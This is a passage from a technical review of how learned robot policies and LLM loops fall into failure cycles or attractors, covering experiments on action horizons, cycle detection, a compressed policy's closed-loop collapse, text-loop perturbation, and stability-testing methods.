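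Human and automatic demonstrations differ in many other ways, so a further test on the table-leg task is stronger evidence. Zeng and colleagues added hidden behaviour to the automatic expert, such as pauses of up to 16 steps and a varying number of alignment movements. Success again peaked at an intermediate horizon.

The benefit of long horizons is usually explained by compounding error, in which small mistakes take the robot into situations that the demonstrations never covered. Compounding error mattered with only 100 demonstrations, when even the policy trained on the automatic expert did best at a horizon of four. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best horizon changed little. Three rounds of expert corrections, with 40 in each, reduced ordinary mistakes such as missed insertions but did not eliminate the runs in which the robot kept aligning the leg without ever picking it up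 or inserting it.

Giving the policy more frames changed which horizon worked best. The table shows successes out of 20 trials on two real tasks, tipping exactly one pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a small bag.

| Frames received | Actions carried out per plan | One pill | Paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 18 | 17 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 11 |

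The reversal appears in both tasks. It is much less certain that the best eight-frame setting improves on the best two-frame setting, since it had three more successes in one task and one more in the other. In simulation with 1,000 demonstrations, the best long-context policy succeeded in 93.2% of runs and the best two-frame policy in 90.6%. With 500 runs each, that difference is only about 1.5 standard errors.

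### What the cycling account explains

The success rates were measured, but the descriptions of repeated alignment come from watching runs, and Zeng and colleagues do not count how many failures were of this kind. They call their explanation of the mechanism informal.

In their simplest example, a person pauses for ten steps before moving on. The images during the pause look alike, so a policy with little memory cannot track how long it has waited and may idle until time runs out. A cycle can also arise from two demonstrations that contain none. If one goes from view 0 to view 1 to view 2, and the other from view 2 to view 3 to view 0, a policy can switch between them and loop forever.

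To keep the policy from getting trapped, the plan has to extend past the whole ambiguous stretch. Zeng and colleagues require this in the pausing example, but they also argue that an execution horizon longer than the cycle prevents trapping. The wiping example shows that such a horizon is not always enough, because a plan of four moves can contain a two-move cycle twice.

It is also unclear whether the observed cycles last forever. The simulated runs stopped at about 120% of the length of the longest demonstration, and the policy drew fresh noise for each plan. Zeng and colleagues found that a policy that repeats a cycle once is likely to repeat it many times, but they give no figures. A tester could run the cycling cases for longer and count how many are still cycling after each pass. The count should keep falling by a constant factor if runs have the same chance of escaping on every pass,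 but level off if some are trapped.

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, ran a separate check with automatically generated demonstrations designed to resemble human ones. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that carried out 25 actions at a time worked. The training program generated new demonstrations continuously, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failure.

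Park and Levine also cite evidence that compounding error is not the full explanation. In work by Lazzati and colleagues, policies that acted on old observations matched policies with long plans, even though they made a new decision at every step. But Park and Levine caution that adding past observations does not always help. In one of Zeng and colleagues' own simulations, on a version of the block-pushing task, longer context substantially reduced overall success.

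### Catching an agent that revisits a state

Exact repetition is easier to detect on a grid. In multi-agent pathfinding, many agents move between cells to reach their own goals without colliding. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to rank each agent's moves inside a conventional search program. When the program always tried the top-ranked move first, agents often went back and forth between two cells. Choosing moves at random reduced this but produced worse routes.

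Their solution is a rule that checks the last few steps, typically fewer than three. It flags an agent if

- the agent has not reached its goal,
- it is in the same cell as before, and
- the same other agents occupy the same neighbouring cells.

The search then returns to the earlier state and ranks that agent's moves by distance to the goal instead of using the network. Jain and colleagues prove that the search still finds a solution whenever one exists. In their tests, removing the rule made the routes noticeably worse.

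The rule can flag an agent that is sensibly waiting for others to pass, and it misses cycles longer than the number of steps it checks. A false alarm does little harm here because the program is only planning and can undo a move. A robot that has already pushed a block cannot simply undo the push. Two camera images are also almost never identical, so the tester must decide how similar they have to be to count as the same state. A recurrence-based attractor finder has the same difficulty with images.

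### When the cycle is the successful behaviour

A detector of repeated states would also flag the policies in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, whose stable cycles are part of successful behaviour. These cycles arise partly because each attempt is followed by a return to the start. But the policies' memory was not reset, and it returned to within about 0.00001 of its earlier value after a full cycle.

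Finite-time Lyapunov exponents over 1,000 steps were negative for trained networks and positive for untrained ones. Most agents soon returned to their cycle after random changes to their memory. Agents took much longer to recover in two video games, Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies or other fish move in ways the agent does not fully control.

A robot stuck aligning a table leg could also have a negative exponent, so the tester still has to check what each cycle achieves.

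Another experiment shows why the network and its environment need to be tested together. The researchers recorded the observations from one cycle and replayed them to the network from 100,000 random memory states. Many runs settled into what the paper calls ghost orbits, stable cycles in which the network's actions would not have produced the observations it was receiving. These cycles could not continue in the real loop. The researchers removed them by keeping only cycles whose actions matched the recording, but this method cannot find a failure cycle whose observations nobody has recorded. The study covers only tasks with repeated attempts, so continuous tasks may behave differently.

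### A compressed policy that never finished the task

A policy can also fail consistently without any evidence of a cycle. Jia (2026), in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, compressed a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The original policy (the teacher) had 12 layers, and the compressed one (the student) had eight. On 600 recorded trajectories, the student predicted gripper actions with 99.6% of the teacher's accuracy and had the same average error in movement direction as the teacher.

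The student then had to put an eggplant into a basket with a simulated robot arm. It failed in all 72 runs, while the teacher succeeded in 40. In a closely monitored set of 24 runs, the student moved the eggplant 18 times and grasped it 11 times, but never got it to the basket. The teacher moved and grasped it 20 times and delivered it 15 times.

The most visible symptom was that the student commanded too little upward movement. On four difficult starts, its commands averaged about 7 millimetres per step lower than the teacher's, and about 10 millimetres lower in the last third of the run. Jia tried several remedies.

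| Change | Successes |
|---|---|
| 5,000 more training steps on the same data | 0 of 24 |
| 5,000 more steps with extra data from similar tasks | 0 of 24 |
| Constant upward correction, six sizes | at most 2 of 36 for each |
| Limit on downward commands once the gripper starts to close, two settings | 0 and 2 of 36 |
| Half of the training data replaced with successful teacher runs | 18 of 36 |

The limit removed the net downward command and left grasping intact, but the arm still did not deliver the eggplant. Changing one part of the action also changes which states the policy reaches next, and the student's actions in those states were still wrong. Training on the teacher's runs brought the student to the teacher's level, which was 17 of 36 on the same starts. A control trained with the same settings but without the teacher's runs never scored more than 1 of 36.

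Jia infers that the student had lacked training on states it reached during the task. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because the new data also differed in other ways, such as coming from the test simulator and including only successes. It also covers only one task and one family of policies.

Each run lasted 120 steps, and Jia does not report where the failed runs would have settled. If missing the deadline counts as failure, these runs show a catastrophic basin in the wider sense, but they do not show a stable wrong attractor. The failure was also not rare. Ordinary closed-loop testing found it immediately, while the comparison with recorded actions missed it.

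### What "attractor" means in a language-model loop

A language-model loop feeds a model's output back into its next input. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, writes the loop as

a(t+1) = LLM(P(a(t)))

where a(t) is the current text and P inserts it into a fixed instruction. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings should get similar lists.

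Tacheny defines a cluster as a stretch of the run in which successive texts have a similarity of at least 0.8 and every text stays within a chosen distance ρ of the cluster's average. The definition allows up to two violations in a row. The attractor is the cluster's average, rescaled to length 1. A loop is contractive if it ends up in one cluster, oscillatory if it alternates between several, and exploratory if it never settles.

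Tacheny tested two instructions in a loop, running each for 50 steps from the same sentence about music. The loop counted as contractive when the model repeatedly rephrased the sentence, but no cluster formed when the model repeatedly summarised and negated it. Tacheny observed no oscillation in either run.

The number of attractors depends on ρ. For the rephrasing loop, Tacheny found five clusters at ρ = 0.1, two at 0.2 and one at 0.3. Using only one starting sentence is a bigger limitation, because an attractor should draw in trajectories from different starts. An instruction to preserve the meaning would probably keep the loop near whatever sentence it began with, which would be closer to neutral stability than to attraction.

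### Pushing a text loop out of its pattern

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) tested stability more directly by inserting text into 30-step loops. The main analysis converted the last 4,000 characters of each conversation into an embedding and sorted the embeddings into 12 groups. It then compared the final group of each disturbed run with that of an undisturbed run from the same start.

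In loops that added each reply to a growing transcript, a disturbance of about 40 tokens of well-chosen text (roughly two sentences) made half of the pairs of runs end in different groups. But 35% of pairs differed even when neither run was disturbed, because the model's output is partly random. The largest increase over this baseline was about 32 percentage points, at 400 tokens.

How often inserted text had a lasting effect depended on how much text the loop kept. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, 36% of runs left their original group after a 400-token insertion and were still outside it at the end. Only about 16% also stayed in the group they had entered right after the insertion. With the full history, the share that left and ended outside their original group reached 50% at around 400 tokens and 75–80% by 1,500. The inserted text drops out of the loop's state after 10 to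 15 steps with the shorter memory, but stays there for the rest of the run with the full history.

Some loops replace their text at every step instead of adding to it. These loops seemed extremely easy to redirect, mainly because the inserted text became the entire next state. When the model instead saw the inserted text once and its own reply became the next state, only 12–32% of runs switched.

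Kaplanski does not claim that these loops are smooth dynamical systems in the strict sense. The state is text, which has no derivatives, and the model samples its replies. Tacheny adds that nobody can verify the conditions that classical stability theorems require, and that an embedding is only a measurement of the text. The equation x(t+1) = f(x(t), w(t)) still applies if x is the full context and w is the random sampling. But a transcript that grows at every step never repeats, so only a summary of it can return to an earlier value.

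Both studies used small, older models, so the particular numbers may not hold for current ones.

### Which methods still work

Plain sampling has the fewest requirements, because it needs a fixed definition of success but no measure of distance between states. The reference distribution must include the memory or context as well as the physical scene. Correlated trials are a risk here too. Jia's 72 runs used only 24 scenes, three times each, so in the worst case the 95% upper bound on the student's success rate would be about 12% instead of 4%.

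When transitions are random, a test of a disturbance needs pairs of undisturbed runs for comparison, as in Kaplanski's study. Even a simulator may not repeat a run exactly. Jia's teacher succeeded in 15 of 24 runs, then in 14 of 24 when Jia repeated the same test, probably because of rounding on the graphics processor.

Splitting works well for text loops because a program can copy the context exactly and random sampling makes the copies diverge. The tester still needs a score that rises as the loop approaches failure, and distance in an embedding may not do so. Importance sampling is harder than splitting for long texts because small mismatches in token probabilities multiply, and thirty replies of 600 characters contain roughly 4,000 tokens. Splitting is impractical on a physical robot because nobody can restore the exact contacts and speeds halfway through a run.

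Edge tracking works only in a modified form, because two texts cannot be averaged into a third and random transitions blur the boundary between outcomes. A tester can vary one quantity, such as the number of inserted tokens, and find the value at which half of the runs fail. This value measures how large a disturbance the loop withstands, but only for that kind of disturbance.

Lyapunov exponents can be computed for a recurrent network's memory, because it consists of continuous numbers, but not directly for text. Latent-space Morse graphs can use images, but their guarantees depend on a condition that nobody can check in practice. Newton-based orbit proofs and Lyapunov certificates need explicit equations for the whole loop, which are rarely available for a robot's camera images and physical contacts.
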